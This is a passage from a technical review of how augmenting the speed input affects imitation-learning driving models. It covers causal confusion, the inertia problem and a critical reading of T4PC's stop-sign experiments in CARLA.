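Both studies altered each image afresh whenever it came up in training instead of storing copies, so the network rarely saw the same version twice. A developer could treat speed the same way by choosing how often to draw frames near stop signs and having the program assign a new speed each time one is drawn. The number of copies would then no longer matter, but there would still be 1,400 distinct images.

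Codevilla, López and colleagues also found it helpful to start with weak alterations and strengthen them in proportion to the training step. They did this to help training converge, but they don't report its effect separately. T4PC could similarly begin with speeds close to the recorded ones and widen the range later. The share of augmented data can stay fixed as the range widens.

### Letting the model's errors decide

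A model's mistakes can show which examples to add to its training data. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) describes a method that generates synthetic road images, keeps only those that a car detector gets wrong, and retrains the detector with them added to the training set. The paper reports an improvement over classic augmentation. It argues that the failed cases contain information the model had not been able to learn from the original data, whereas classic augmentation is done without regard to what the model has already learned.

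Under this method the developer doesn't fix the share in advance. As the model improves, failures become harder to find and fewer new examples enter the dataset. The developer must still decide which failures to keep. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, drew failures at random or chose those most similar to one another. It also generated new ones using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the failures vary. Random selection gives variety, while choosing similar failures concentrates the added data on one weakness.

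The method needs a way to recognise a failure. This is simple for synthetic images, because the program that generates each image sets the number of cars in it. For T4PC, the postcondition could identify failures. A developer could run the model on each frame near a stop sign at many speeds and keep only the versions in which the model fails to brake fully. If it usually braked fully at 0.5 m/s but often failed to at 4 m/s, most of the new examples would have speeds around 4 m/s.

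A gentler version allocates new examples in proportion to the model's sensitivity, which the developer measures by changing held-out examples by different amounts and recording how much the errors grow. Both approaches add more examples where the model is weak, which a fixed δ cannot do. But a high failure rate can also mean that the rule is wrong at that speed, a problem more copies would make worse, or that the sign is too small to see, which more copies would not fix.

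The most thorough approach is to search over augmentation policies, meaning combinations of transformation, strength and frequency. The developer trains a model with each policy and keeps the policy whose model performs best in validation. This tests the share directly but takes a long time. In T4PC's controlled experiment, 15 passes through the data took about five hours. Five values of δ for each of the two stop-sign rules make 25 combinations. Training five models for each combination, as Toledo and colleagues did to average out chance, would take 625 hours at that rate, not counting test drives. The search also needs a validation measure that reflects actual driving, or it will select the policy that best imitates recorded steering.

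### Experiments that vary the share

Several recent studies have measured how the amount of synthetic data affects driving models. The best share differs between studies, largely because the added data differ.

In *RAP*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) replaced photographs with simple drawings of the same kind of scene, showing vehicles as coloured boxes and the road as lines and surfaces. They cut the share of real images from 100 per cent to 50, 20, 5 and 1 per cent, and trained the network to represent drawings and photographs in similar ways. With half the images replaced, the network predicted human driving paths better than with real images alone. This gain cannot come from having more examples, because the dataset stayed at 85,000 examples throughout.

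In a second experiment they added scenes drawn from the viewpoint of other vehicles to the 85,000 real examples. The error, measured as the average distance between the human path and the closest of the model's proposed paths, followed the curve

error = 1.2173 − 0.021 ln(x),

where x is the number of added examples. The last column below comes from this formula.

| Added examples | Share of the dataset | Error on the fitted curve |
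|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.07 m |
| 10,000 | 11% | 1.02 m |
| 100,000 | 54% | 0.98 m |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 0.93 m |

Each tenfold increase in the number of examples lowers the error by about 5 centimetres. Each of the first 10,000 examples therefore reduces the error much more than each of the last 900,000, but performance does not peak at any particular share. Every added example showed a different view or moment, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of adding a twentieth speed to the same photograph.

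The choice of test can matter more than the share when judging whether augmented data helps. When Feng and colleagues added 8,500 drawn examples of a car recovering from a deviation, about 9 per cent of the total, the score on the first version of the NAVSIM driving benchmark stayed at 92.5. On the second version, which also tests the model after it has left the recorded path, the score rose from 32.5 to 36.9.

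Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, found that the best amount depends on the type of model. They kept about 100,000 real scenes fixed and added up to 237,000 simulated ones, in which the car strays from its recorded path and a rule-based planner supplies the correct continuation. They then fitted each model's score S to the total number of examples N with

S(N) = a(log N)² + b log N + c.

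If a is close to zero, every doubling of the data brings the same gain. If a is negative, the score eventually peaks and falls.

A regression model that predicts a single path stopped improving and began to get worse when there were as many simulated scenes as real ones. A model of similar size that can represent several possible paths kept improving. The researchers attribute the decline to training on many different continuations of the same real scene, which pushes the single-path model towards predicting their average. Data was added in at most five rounds, so each curve has few points and the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

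A third model scored 44.4 when trained with 120,000 simulated scenes in which other traffic reacts to the car, and 43.7 with 141,000 scenes in which it doesn't. A larger version of the model also did better with the smaller, reactive dataset. These results are hard to explain if the share of simulated data is what counts. Part of the benefit of simulation may come from familiarity, because the benchmark's second stage uses images made with the same rendering technique as the training data. But scores also rose on a separate test with only real scenes, from 81.5 to 84.4 for the single-path model.

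Much larger synthetic shares can work when real data are scarce. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) combined 47,553 simulated hard cases with different fractions of a real dataset of 28,130 examples. A model trained on the simulated cases and about a fifth of the real data, a mix that was almost 90 per cent simulated, matched one trained on all the real data alone.

*WorkIng* (2026), a study of motorway work zones, compared training on real data, on simulated data and on both. Models trained only on simulated data missed the recorded path by 7 to 9 metres, roughly ten times the error of any model trained with real data. Adding the simulated data to the real data reduced path errors by 7 to 15 per cent and collision rates by 18 to 45 per cent. The best share of simulated data therefore lies between none and all, but a comparison of three mixtures is not enough to find it.

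T4PC's augmented share of 16 per cent is modest by comparison, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it is too high in itself. However, the experiments all added new images, so they don't show how often a developer should reuse 1,400 old ones. Toledo and colleagues report results for only one pair of thresholds. A small experiment could fill much of this gap by keeping δ at 10 per cent and drawing the copies from 350, 700 and 1,400 frames. If performance rose with the number of frames, recording more stop signs would be more useful than adding more speeds.

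## Why varying the speed input could remove a learned shortcut

In recorded driving, the current speed predicts the next action very well. A car travelling at 50 km/h usually continues at 50 km/h, and a stationary car usually stays still for the next tenth of a second. A model can therefore imitate the recordings closely while making little use of the camera image. Training on twenty copies of one stop-sign photograph, each with a different speed but the same label, may reduce this reliance on speed, because speed doesn't predict the label in those copies and the model has to use the image instead. The copies add little information about what stop signs look like.

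### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to brake from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. But on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian ahead. This mistake is called causal confusion, because the model treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. Held-out recordings don't expose the mistake, because the light and the braking coincide there too.

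To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave networks the expert's previous action as an extra input in simple control tasks and Atari games. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

In the tasks with numerical inputs, the comparison networks received random noise in place of the previous action, which amounts to randomising a misleading input in every example. With more demonstrations, these networks approached the expert's performance. However, the tasks did not require the previous action, whereas a driving model may need to know the car's speed.

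For driving, the paper reproduces results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. Two otherwise identical networks learned from overhead images, but only one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
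| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The results vary widely, especially for collisions. Past positions also contain information about earlier steering as well as speed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

### The inertia problem

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, 2023) describes the inertia problem, the tendency of a stopped car to stay stopped, as a special case of causal confusion.

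Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and a camera records ten frames per second. That gives 300 frames with zero speed and no acceleration, followed by perhaps five in which the driver pulls away from a standstill. A model that always predicts no acceleration at zero speed is right in 98 per cent of these frames. When this model drives, the car stays still, so the next speed input is also zero and the model makes the same prediction again.

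Cultrera and colleagues trained a model in the CARLA simulator that received an image, the car's speed, and its own previous steering, throttle and brake values. The first stage learned whether to stop or go from labels for the actual reasons to stop (traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles), and the second stage produced the controls. They counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still for eight seconds before time ran out. In new weather on empty streets, the two-stage model failed this way in 8 per cent of drives, compared with 40 per cent for a version without the first stage. In the training conditions, the rates were 1 and 17 per cent.

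That improvement came from the stop-or-go stage, since both versions had the same kind of speed input. The team also added random noise to all four input values. For speed, which ranged from 0 to 10, the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the percentage of successful drives on empty streets, in regular traffic and in dense traffic.

| Test conditions | Without noise | With noise |
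|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 94 / 88 / 48 | 98 / 90 / 50 |
| New weather | 90 / 72 / 36 | 90 / 88 / 52 |
| New town | 70 / 48 / 28 | 72 / 54 / 32 |
| New town and weather | 72 / 40 / 16 | 84 / 58 / 28 |

The noise made little difference in familiar conditions and helped a good deal in some unfamiliar ones. This is fairly direct evidence for augmenting the vehicle's state. But the paper gives no inertia rates for the model without noise, so the additional successes may have had causes other than a drop in stuck cars.

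Some cars also stand still for reasons unrelated to speed. The researchers examined 50 drives in which the car appeared to show inertia at a traffic light. They took the part of the image that most influenced the model and searched the training data for the most similar regions. When the car was stuck at a green light, the matches were red lights in 56 per cent of cases and pedestrians crossing in 18 per cent. These were apparently perception errors, which changing the speed input would not correct.

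### A linear example

A model with two inputs shows how randomising speed makes the model rely less on speed and more on the other input. Let s be a cue from the scene, such as how clear the road is, v the speed, and a the recorded acceleration, all standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between s and v, 0.8 between s and a, and 0.9 between v and a.

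The model predicts a as a weighted sum of s and v, with the weights that minimise the squared error. For standardised inputs, the weight on speed is

(r_va − r_sv · r_sa)/(1 − r_sv²),

where each r is a correlation. Now replace the speed with an independent random value in a share p of the examples and keep their labels. Both correlations that involve speed shrink by the factor 1 − p, so the weight on speed becomes

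(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64(1 − p)²).

The last column below gives the model's output when the car is slower than average (v = −1) but the road is clearer than average (s = 1). This resembles a car at a light that has just turned green, and is rare in the recordings.

| Share p | Weight on scene | Weight on speed | Squared error on recorded driving | Output for the slow car on a clear road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
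| 0 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

This illustration uses invented correlations and doesn't show how any real driving model behaves. A neural network can combine speed and scene in far more complicated ways, so its reliance on speed may fall faster or more slowly than in this example.

Two features probably hold beyond this example. First, randomising only a tenth of the speeds removes a third of the weight on speed. Second, open-loop error, which is measured on recorded driving, rises with each row of the table because speed helps predict what the drivers did. A developer who judged the change by that error alone would therefore reject it.

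### When speed is a real cause

The three correlations fit two explanations that differ on whether the model should use speed. In the first, the right acceleration depends only on the scene, and an unrecorded factor, such as the driver's mood, affects both speed and acceleration. The correct weight on speed is then 0, and full randomisation produces it. In the second, good drivers respond to their own speed with a weight of 0.72, so randomisation removes information the model needs. The developer can't tell from the recordings which explanation is right, and has to decide on other grounds, such as the physics of braking or a traffic rule.

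At a stop sign, the model does need the car's speed to tell whether it is arriving or setting off. About 97 per cent of the stop-sign frames in T4PC's augmented dataset (40,365 of 41,759) are copies with new speeds. If the copies came from a mixed pool of moving and stopped cars, as the counts suggest, their speeds are almost unrelated to the recorded actions. For p = 0.97, the linear formula gives speed a weight of about 0.01. A model trained on those labels alone would learn to act the same way at the sign whether the car was moving or stopped.

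T4PC counters this with masking and the property loss, so the model learns about speed at a stop sign mostly from the two rules and only slightly from the recorded drivers.

Cultrera and colleagues trained a version of their driving model with a random vector in place of speed, steering, throttle and brake, and kept the stop-or-go training. Its success rate in regular traffic fell from 90 to 50 per cent in the training conditions, and from 58 to 16 per cent in a new town with new weather. They explain that a single image rarely shows how fast the car is moving or whether it is already turning. Replacing an input with noise helped in the control tasks of de Haan and colleagues, but it did serious damage here. Adding moderate noise to the speed input is a compromise, since a model can still tell a speed of 8 from a speed of 2 when each is off by about 1.

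### True and false invariances

In the general theory of augmentation, a similar choice is a trade-off between variance and bias. Variance is how much a learned model would change if it were trained on a different sample of the same data. Bias is the systematic error that remains no matter how much data there is.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, study transformations that form a group, meaning that one can undo them and apply them one after another. They call a transformation g an exact invariance if the transformed input together with its old label, (gX, Y), has the same probability distribution as (X, Y). Training on all transformed copies then amounts to averaging over them. For any quantity f that one calculates from the data, with average f̄ over the copies,

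Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)].

The expected value of f stays the same, and its variance falls by the last term, the typical variation among copies of one example, so copies that hardly differ bring almost no gain. In a simulation estimating 100 averages that read the same forwards and backwards, adding the reversed data halved the mean squared error.

A smaller version of this calculation, for braking, shows how a false invariance can increase error. Suppose drivers' braking at each of two speeds varies around the correct value with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and there are n recordings per speed. Averaging the recordings for each speed separately gives a mean squared error of 1/n. Using every label for both speeds doubles the number of values to average, but the error becomes 1/(2n) + D²/4, where D is the difference between the two correct values.

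To stop within 10 metres, a car needs 1.54 m/s² at 20 km/h and 1.87 m/s² at 22 km/h, so D is about 0.32.

| Recordings per speed | Separate averages | Shared labels, if D = 0 | Shared labels, if D = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.027 |

Sharing the labels is slightly wrong, but it reduces the error with ten recordings. With a thousand, it makes the error about 27 times as large. Chen, Dobriban and Lee prove a general version of this for approximate invariances. As the number of samples n grows, the gain from lower variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the false invariance still shifts the solution by the same amount. A slightly false relation is therefore most defensible for rare situations, which is where T4PC applies it.

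Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation*, show that augmenting with a true invariance lowers the variance of the data but does not always lower the variance of the final estimate. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) warns that badly chosen transformations can add bias that outweighs the benefit of augmentation. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) reports that, in experiments with simplified models, bias hardly rose at the strengths practitioners use and rose markedly only with unrealistically strong augmentation. Its explanation is that a model too simple for its task is already biased, so a little more bias makes no visible difference. Replacing the speed input with a random value from the car's whole range is a strong change,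 so this result may not apply to it.

This theory also doesn't fit the purpose of speed augmentation. An exact invariance leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, whereas randomising speed deliberately breaks the link between speed and action in the recordings. The trained model is therefore biased relative to the best predictor of recorded driving, even when every label is right. In the linear example, removing the shortcut introduces this bias, which raises the error from 0.17 to 0.36.

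*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) argues that transforming an input without changing the process that produces the outcome amounts to an intervention, as if an experimenter had set the input at random. This can reduce the bias from hidden factors that affect both input and outcome. The paper supports this with theory, simulations of a linear model and some real data. The method requires that the right output not depend on the changed input, which is true of speed only in limited situations.

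### Other ways to weaken the shortcut

A developer can also hide the speed at random during training, which is called dropout. Bansal and colleagues used it on inputs that might reveal past actions. Dropout never pairs an image with a false speed, so it avoids wrong combinations of speed and label. How much it weakens the shortcut depends on what the model receives in place of the hidden speed. The table gives the weight on speed in the linear example.

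| Share of examples changed | Random speed | Average speed | A signal that the speed is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Replacing the true speed with a random value causes errors in a model that relies on speed, so training sharply reduces the weight on that input. Replacing it with the average speed only removes information. If the input also includes an explicit signal that speed is missing, a sufficiently flexible model can learn a separate rule for those cases and keep the old shortcut when speed is present.

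De Haan and colleagues add a step to a similar kind of training. Their network learns with random subsets of its inputs hidden and also receives a list of the visible ones. They then run it with different subsets visible, or ask an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, and keep the subset that works best. This did significantly better than dropout alone. However, n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, or about a billion for 30 inputs.

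*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection and proposes a less demanding way to select variables. Its system compresses a bird's-eye view into 128 variables and keeps only the two whose past values help to predict the car's future speed. In CARLA, the paper reports more than 75 per cent less inertia and over 30 per cent fewer collisions than earlier methods. The selection identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences speed. Otherwise it could pick something like the dashboard light, which also predicts that the car is about to slow down.

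Another approach trains the network to estimate speed from the image as an extra task. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced this for a model called CILRS. The image-processing part of the network serves both driving and speed estimation, so it has to retain features related to speed. This approach doesn't change the data or stop the controller from using the speed input.

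Cultrera and colleagues argue that speed prediction overcompensates for inertia and causes collisions. In regular traffic, CILRS, which predicts speed, ended 17 per cent of its drives in a collision in the training conditions and 22 per cent in new weather, compared with 9 and 11 per cent for their own model. But the two models also process images differently, so speed prediction may not be the cause. Still, Samsami and colleagues point out that a car that accelerates more readily gets stuck less often but hits other cars more often, so they add the two failure rates together when they compare methods.

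### CausalVAD with a false speed

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, try to remove misleading correlations inside the network. If a background factor Z, such as the type of road, influences both the scene S and the driver's plan Y, the recorded link between S and Y overstates or understates the effect of S. A standard correction, called backdoor adjustment, is

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z).

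It averages over all backgrounds, weighting each by its overall frequency rather than by how often it appears with the scene s. The backgrounds are unlabelled, so the team groups the internal representations of an existing driving model, VAD, into 19 typical patterns and uses these as substitutes.

To measure how much the models rely on speed, they were given false speeds on nuScenes, a dataset of real-world driving. The table shows the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds, and the share of plans that result in a collision.

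| Speed given to the model | VAD-tiny: distance | VAD-tiny: collisions | CausalVAD: distance | CausalVAD: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.44% | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.02% | 4.80 m | 1.20% |
| Half | 3.80 m | 0.99% | 2.84 m | 0.29% |
| One and a half times | 4.08 m | 1.67% | 3.26 m | 0.88% |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 11.62% | 6.01 m | 5.19% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that CausalVAD depends much less on speed than VAD-tiny does. The difference is large when the speed input is set to 100 m/s (360 km/h). It is smaller when the input is set to zero, which increases VAD-tiny's error by a factor of 9.4 and CausalVAD's by a factor of 8.9. When the input is half the true speed, CausalVAD's error grows by a slightly larger factor than VAD-tiny's.

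How small the change ought to be is also unclear. A car travelling steadily at 10 m/s is 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. A planner that receives 5 m/s and correctly plans to hold that speed will be off by 5, 10 and 15 metres, an average of 10. The test therefore penalises correct use of speed as well as excessive reliance on it. A driving model should ignore an absurd input such as 100 m/s but respond to the difference between 5 and 10 m/s. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) also perturbs the speed input on nuScenes, and its results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

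In the closed-loop simulator Bench2Drive, CausalVAD completed 19.4 per cent of routes successfully, compared with 14.2 per cent for VAD-tiny. That test did not isolate the effect of speed, and the method targets correlations between objects, road layout and other traffic.

### Reliance on speed in recent models

The shortcut has persisted across several generations of driving models. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's own motion data alone were enough for state-of-the-art open-loop planning on nuScenes. It attributes this partly to the dataset, in which about three-quarters of the scenes show driving straight ahead.

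Vision-language models show a similar tendency. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave such models the car's speed and asked them to classify its current speed or make a related judgement. Correct values improved most models' scores, and wrong values pushed them below chance. Showing the models five successive frames, in which the true motion was visible, did almost nothing to reduce the harm from wrong values. Changing only the speed value, as T4PC does, may therefore influence such models even when the other inputs contradict it.

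*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test, on Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it generates a path. Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned speed and distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This alone doesn't prove a fault, since no driver can plan a distance without knowing the car's speed.

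Their matched scenes are better evidence. The team placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in CARLA and compared each scene with an otherwise identical one without it. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images, yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into it. The failure persisted in closed-loop driving. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped ahead, it slowed by about 2 m/s on average and hit the vehicle in 13.

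Cercola and colleagues then used the obstacle's exact position to correct the path while the model was generating it, and collisions in those 24 scenes fell to zero. The model could therefore produce a safe stop without retraining. All the hazards were simulated or edited into reconstructed scenes, because recordings rarely show a car heading straight for a stationary obstacle.

In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning had little influence on the path it produced. The path stayed nearly the same when the benchmark inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration. Vision and the car's past motion both mattered. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that dependence on images is uneven and differs between open-loop and closed-loop tests, so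 a single experiment may not show how much a model uses its cameras.

Removing the speed input may not be enough either. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, which plans from video without receiving the car's speed. It collided in the same scenes as Alpamayo-1.5 at the same rate, and it left the drivable surface in most runs. The two models also differ in their training data and design, but the result suggests that a model without the shortcut won't necessarily brake for what it sees.

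## The stop-sign experiment and what it can show

TCP often failed to brake at stop signs. Toledo and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. They combined the copied frames with a penalty for breaking the two stop-sign rules, so the copies are only one possible cause of the improvement they found.

### How T4PC trains on the prepared data

T4PC calculates a masked loss for each example. It starts with the ordinary training loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the recorded label, and sets that loss to zero if the label violates a property that applies to the example.

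T4PC also calculates a property loss for each rule that applies. If the rule allows outputs from l to u, an output v inside this range has zero loss. Outside the range, the loss is the distance to the nearer end, which is the smaller of |v − l| and |v − u|.

The red-light rule allows accelerations from −1 to −0.25. An output of 0.10 is 0.35 above that range, so its property loss is 0.35. An output of −0.60 is within the range and has a loss of 0. At a stop sign, a moving car must brake at −1, so an output of −0.60 has a loss of 0.40.

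The total loss for an example is

L = L_masked + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …,

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the property losses and each λ is a weight. Every weight starts at zero. After each pass through the data, T4PC updates it:

new λᵢ = old λᵢ + ρ · (sum of Lᵢ over all examples).

The step ρ was 0.1 for TCP. A rule that the model keeps breaking gains weight with every pass.

This scheme comes from Lagrangian optimisation, which adds a weighted penalty for breaking each constraint and adjusts the weights during the calculation. T4PC follows the framework in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020), which alternates between training the network and updating the weights. In the more usual version, described in *Position* (2025), a weight falls when the model satisfies the constraint by a margin. T4PC's weights can never fall, because a distance is never negative. They are also zero during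 the first pass, so the model learns nothing from examples with masked labels until the second. The shortest TCP runs had only five passes.

The size of the weights depends on whether the update uses the sum of the property loss or its average over the dataset. After augmentation, 27,418 examples fell under the rule for moving cars. If their average property loss is 0.5 in the first pass, the sum is 13,709 and the weight becomes 1,371. Obeying the rule would then matter far more than imitating the driver. *Optimization Learning* (2025) gives the same kind of update but uses the average. The weight would then be 0.0056, and the rule would hardly matter even after 15 passes. The formula in the T4PC paper uses the sum, but the code may differ, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check it.

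Toledo and colleagues present the automatic weights as a way to avoid tuning parameters by hand, but they still had to tune the step. For Interfuser, they reduced ρ to 0.001 because higher values disrupted ordinary training.

### Adding examples and adding a penalty

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) treats data augmentation and training with logical constraints as separate families of methods. An added example gives the model one output to imitate, whereas a constraint penalty can allow a range of outputs. A rule such as "the output must exceed 2" can't serve directly as the penalty, because it is either true or false and gives training no direction in which to improve. The Vehicle text explains how to convert such a rule into a quantity that changes gradually. For this rule, the quantity can be the shortfall, 2 minus the output, which shrinks as the output approaches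 2.

Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, trained a network in the racing simulator TORCS with penalties for breaking two rules about steering away from the edge of the track. They also note that the model learns from a rule only if the data includes situations where the rule applies. In their tests, giving the rules more weight reduced both the steering error and a measure of dangerous steering up to a point, but too much weight made training worse.

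*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a common form of property-driven training that adds a logical loss to the prediction loss and searches around each data point for the input that most violates the rule. T4PC checks its rules only on the examples in the dataset, without such a search, so the copies with new speeds determine where near a stop sign the penalty acts.

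Neither method guarantees that the trained model will satisfy the rule. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), training with constraints greatly increased the share of predictions that satisfied them, but the researchers still had to verify the network separately. Some other methods build a constraint into the network so that it cannot produce a forbidden output.

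For T4PC's stop-sign rules, a penalty is almost equivalent to a training example. When the car is moving, the rules allow only an output of −1, so the property loss is the absolute error against a label of −1, which in effect relabels the frame "full braking". The red-light penalty differs because it stops at −0.25, and the recorded driver's behavior determines how much harder the model learns to brake.

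### Results for TCP

The team fine-tuned the published version of TCP for 5, 10 or 15 passes through the data. These are 8, 17 and 25 per cent of the original 60 passes, though the paper gives them as roughly 10, 15 and 20 per cent. For each length, the team trained five models with T4PC and five without it. Each model drove ten routes in CARLA's Town 05 five times, which gave 25 results with T4PC and 25 without it at each length. The routes did not appear in the training or validation data, though the validation data did include other frames from Town 05.

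The table gives averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) summarise the driving score as the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. The T4PC paper does not state the unit of the infraction figures.

| Training length | Version | Stop-sign infractions | Vehicle blocked | Collisions with vehicles | Driving score |
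|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Without T4PC | 0.98 ± 0.22 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.14 | 79.20 ± 4.34 |
| 10% | With T4PC | 0.54 ± 0.20 | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 81.09 ± 6.58 |
| 15% | Without T4PC | 1.02 ± 0.17 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 78.37 ± 3.48 |
| 15% | With T4PC | 0.59 ± 0.18 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.13 | 81.98 ± 5.16 |
| 20% | Without T4PC | 1.06 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 75.99 ± 3.31 |
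| 20% | With T4PC | 0.76 ± 0.23 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 81.81 ± 4.77 |

Stop-sign infractions were 38 per cent lower with T4PC across the three run lengths. The reduction was 45 per cent in the shortest runs but only 28 per cent in the longest, which is surprising because the penalty weights can only grow.

The driving score shows the opposite trend, with T4PC's lead growing from 1.9 to 5.8 points. T4PC's own score hardly changed; the lead grew because the models without T4PC got worse with more fine-tuning. The paper gives no score for TCP before fine-tuning, so T4PC may have improved the original model or only prevented some of the damage from fine-tuning.

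The main side effect appeared in the shortest training runs, where blocked-vehicle infractions rose from 0.00 to 0.09. *CaRL* (2025), which also trains driving models in CARLA, counts a car as blocked when it has not exceeded 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds, though CARLA's official limit may differ. The stop-sign rules could cause this blocking, because a model that obeyed them literally would brake again at 0.1 m/s and barely move. With longer training, blocked cars became rarer and stop-sign infractions more common, which fits a model that gradually follows the rules less strictly. The published figures cannot confirm this explanation.

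Toledo and colleagues ran t-tests on the 25 results per version and found significant reductions in stop-sign infractions at all three lengths and significant gains in driving score at 15 and 20 per cent. However, the 25 results come from only five models, and results from the same model are not independent. On the most cautious assumption, that all the variation lies between models, each version has only five independent observations. Recalculating from the published averages on that assumption still gives a significant fall in stop-sign infractions at 10 and 15 per cent, but not at 20. The gains in driving score and the rise in blocked vehicles are no longer significant. The fall in stop-sign infractions is therefore fairly secure, but the side effects and overall scores are less so.

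### What the comparison leaves open

The T4PC paper reports no experiment testing its claim that changing the speed "helps increase the DNN robustness". It never uses the copies and the property loss separately in training, and it does not measure how the models respond to altered speed readings.

It is also unclear whether the models without T4PC saw the copies. The appendix describes the augmented dataset as the one that T4PC uses. According to a footnote, the comparison models allowed fine-tuning on "the same data we collected from CARLA", which suggests the 206,268 original frames. If so, the models with and without T4PC differ in the copies, the masking and the property loss all at once. The T4PC models would also have received about 20 per cent more updates, because with batches of 256, a pass through the augmented data has about 964 batches, compared with 806 for the original data.

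On the other reading, the comparison models did train on the copies, but without masking to protect them from the contradictory labels on copies that crossed the 0.1 m/s threshold. Those labels could explain why these models got worse with longer training. On either reading, the experiment tests T4PC as a whole and can't isolate the effect of the copies.

Other work on penalties has the same difficulty. *What Matters to Enhance Traffic Rule Compliance of Imitation Learning* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) adds penalties for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and taking bends too fast. It reports a driving score 8.5 per cent above the baselines on long routes in Town 05, but that figure is for the whole method, which also changes how the network combines camera and lidar data.

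### Copied labels that add nothing

The formulas suggest that the recorded labels on the copies contributed very little, though the paper doesn't report how many labels T4PC masked. Each stop-sign rule accepts only one acceleration from TCP, −1 for a moving car and 0.75 for a stopped one. If the driver of a moving car brakes at −0.95, the label violates the rule and T4PC masks it.

| Recorded acceleration | Speed in the copy | Rule requires | Recorded label |
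|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 m/s | −1 | used |
| −0.8 | 0.5 m/s | −1 | masked |
| 0.75 | 0.5 m/s | −1 | masked |
| 0.75 | 0.05 m/s | 0.75 | used |
| 0.4 | 0.05 m/s | 0.75 | masked |
| −1 | 0.05 m/s | 0.75 | masked |

A label stays unmasked only if it equals the value that the rule requires, so the recorded acceleration gives the model no information beyond the rule. It can only train the model toward that value earlier than the property loss does, because that loss has zero weight in the first pass.

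If the code follows the formulas, the model learned when to brake from the rules, not from the relation "change the speed, keep the control output". The copies supplied images and speeds to which the rules applied. Some copies showed the same stop sign at speeds above and below 0.1 m/s and required opposite actions, which trained the model to depend strongly on speed at that threshold and ignore it on either side. This differs from the general insensitivity to speed that could weaken a learned shortcut.

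Masking removes the wrong acceleration, but as written it also removes the steering part of the loss, because it sets the whole ordinary loss for an example to zero. The stop-sign rules don't mention steering, so the model must learn how to steer near a stop sign from the remaining examples.

### Results without augmented copies

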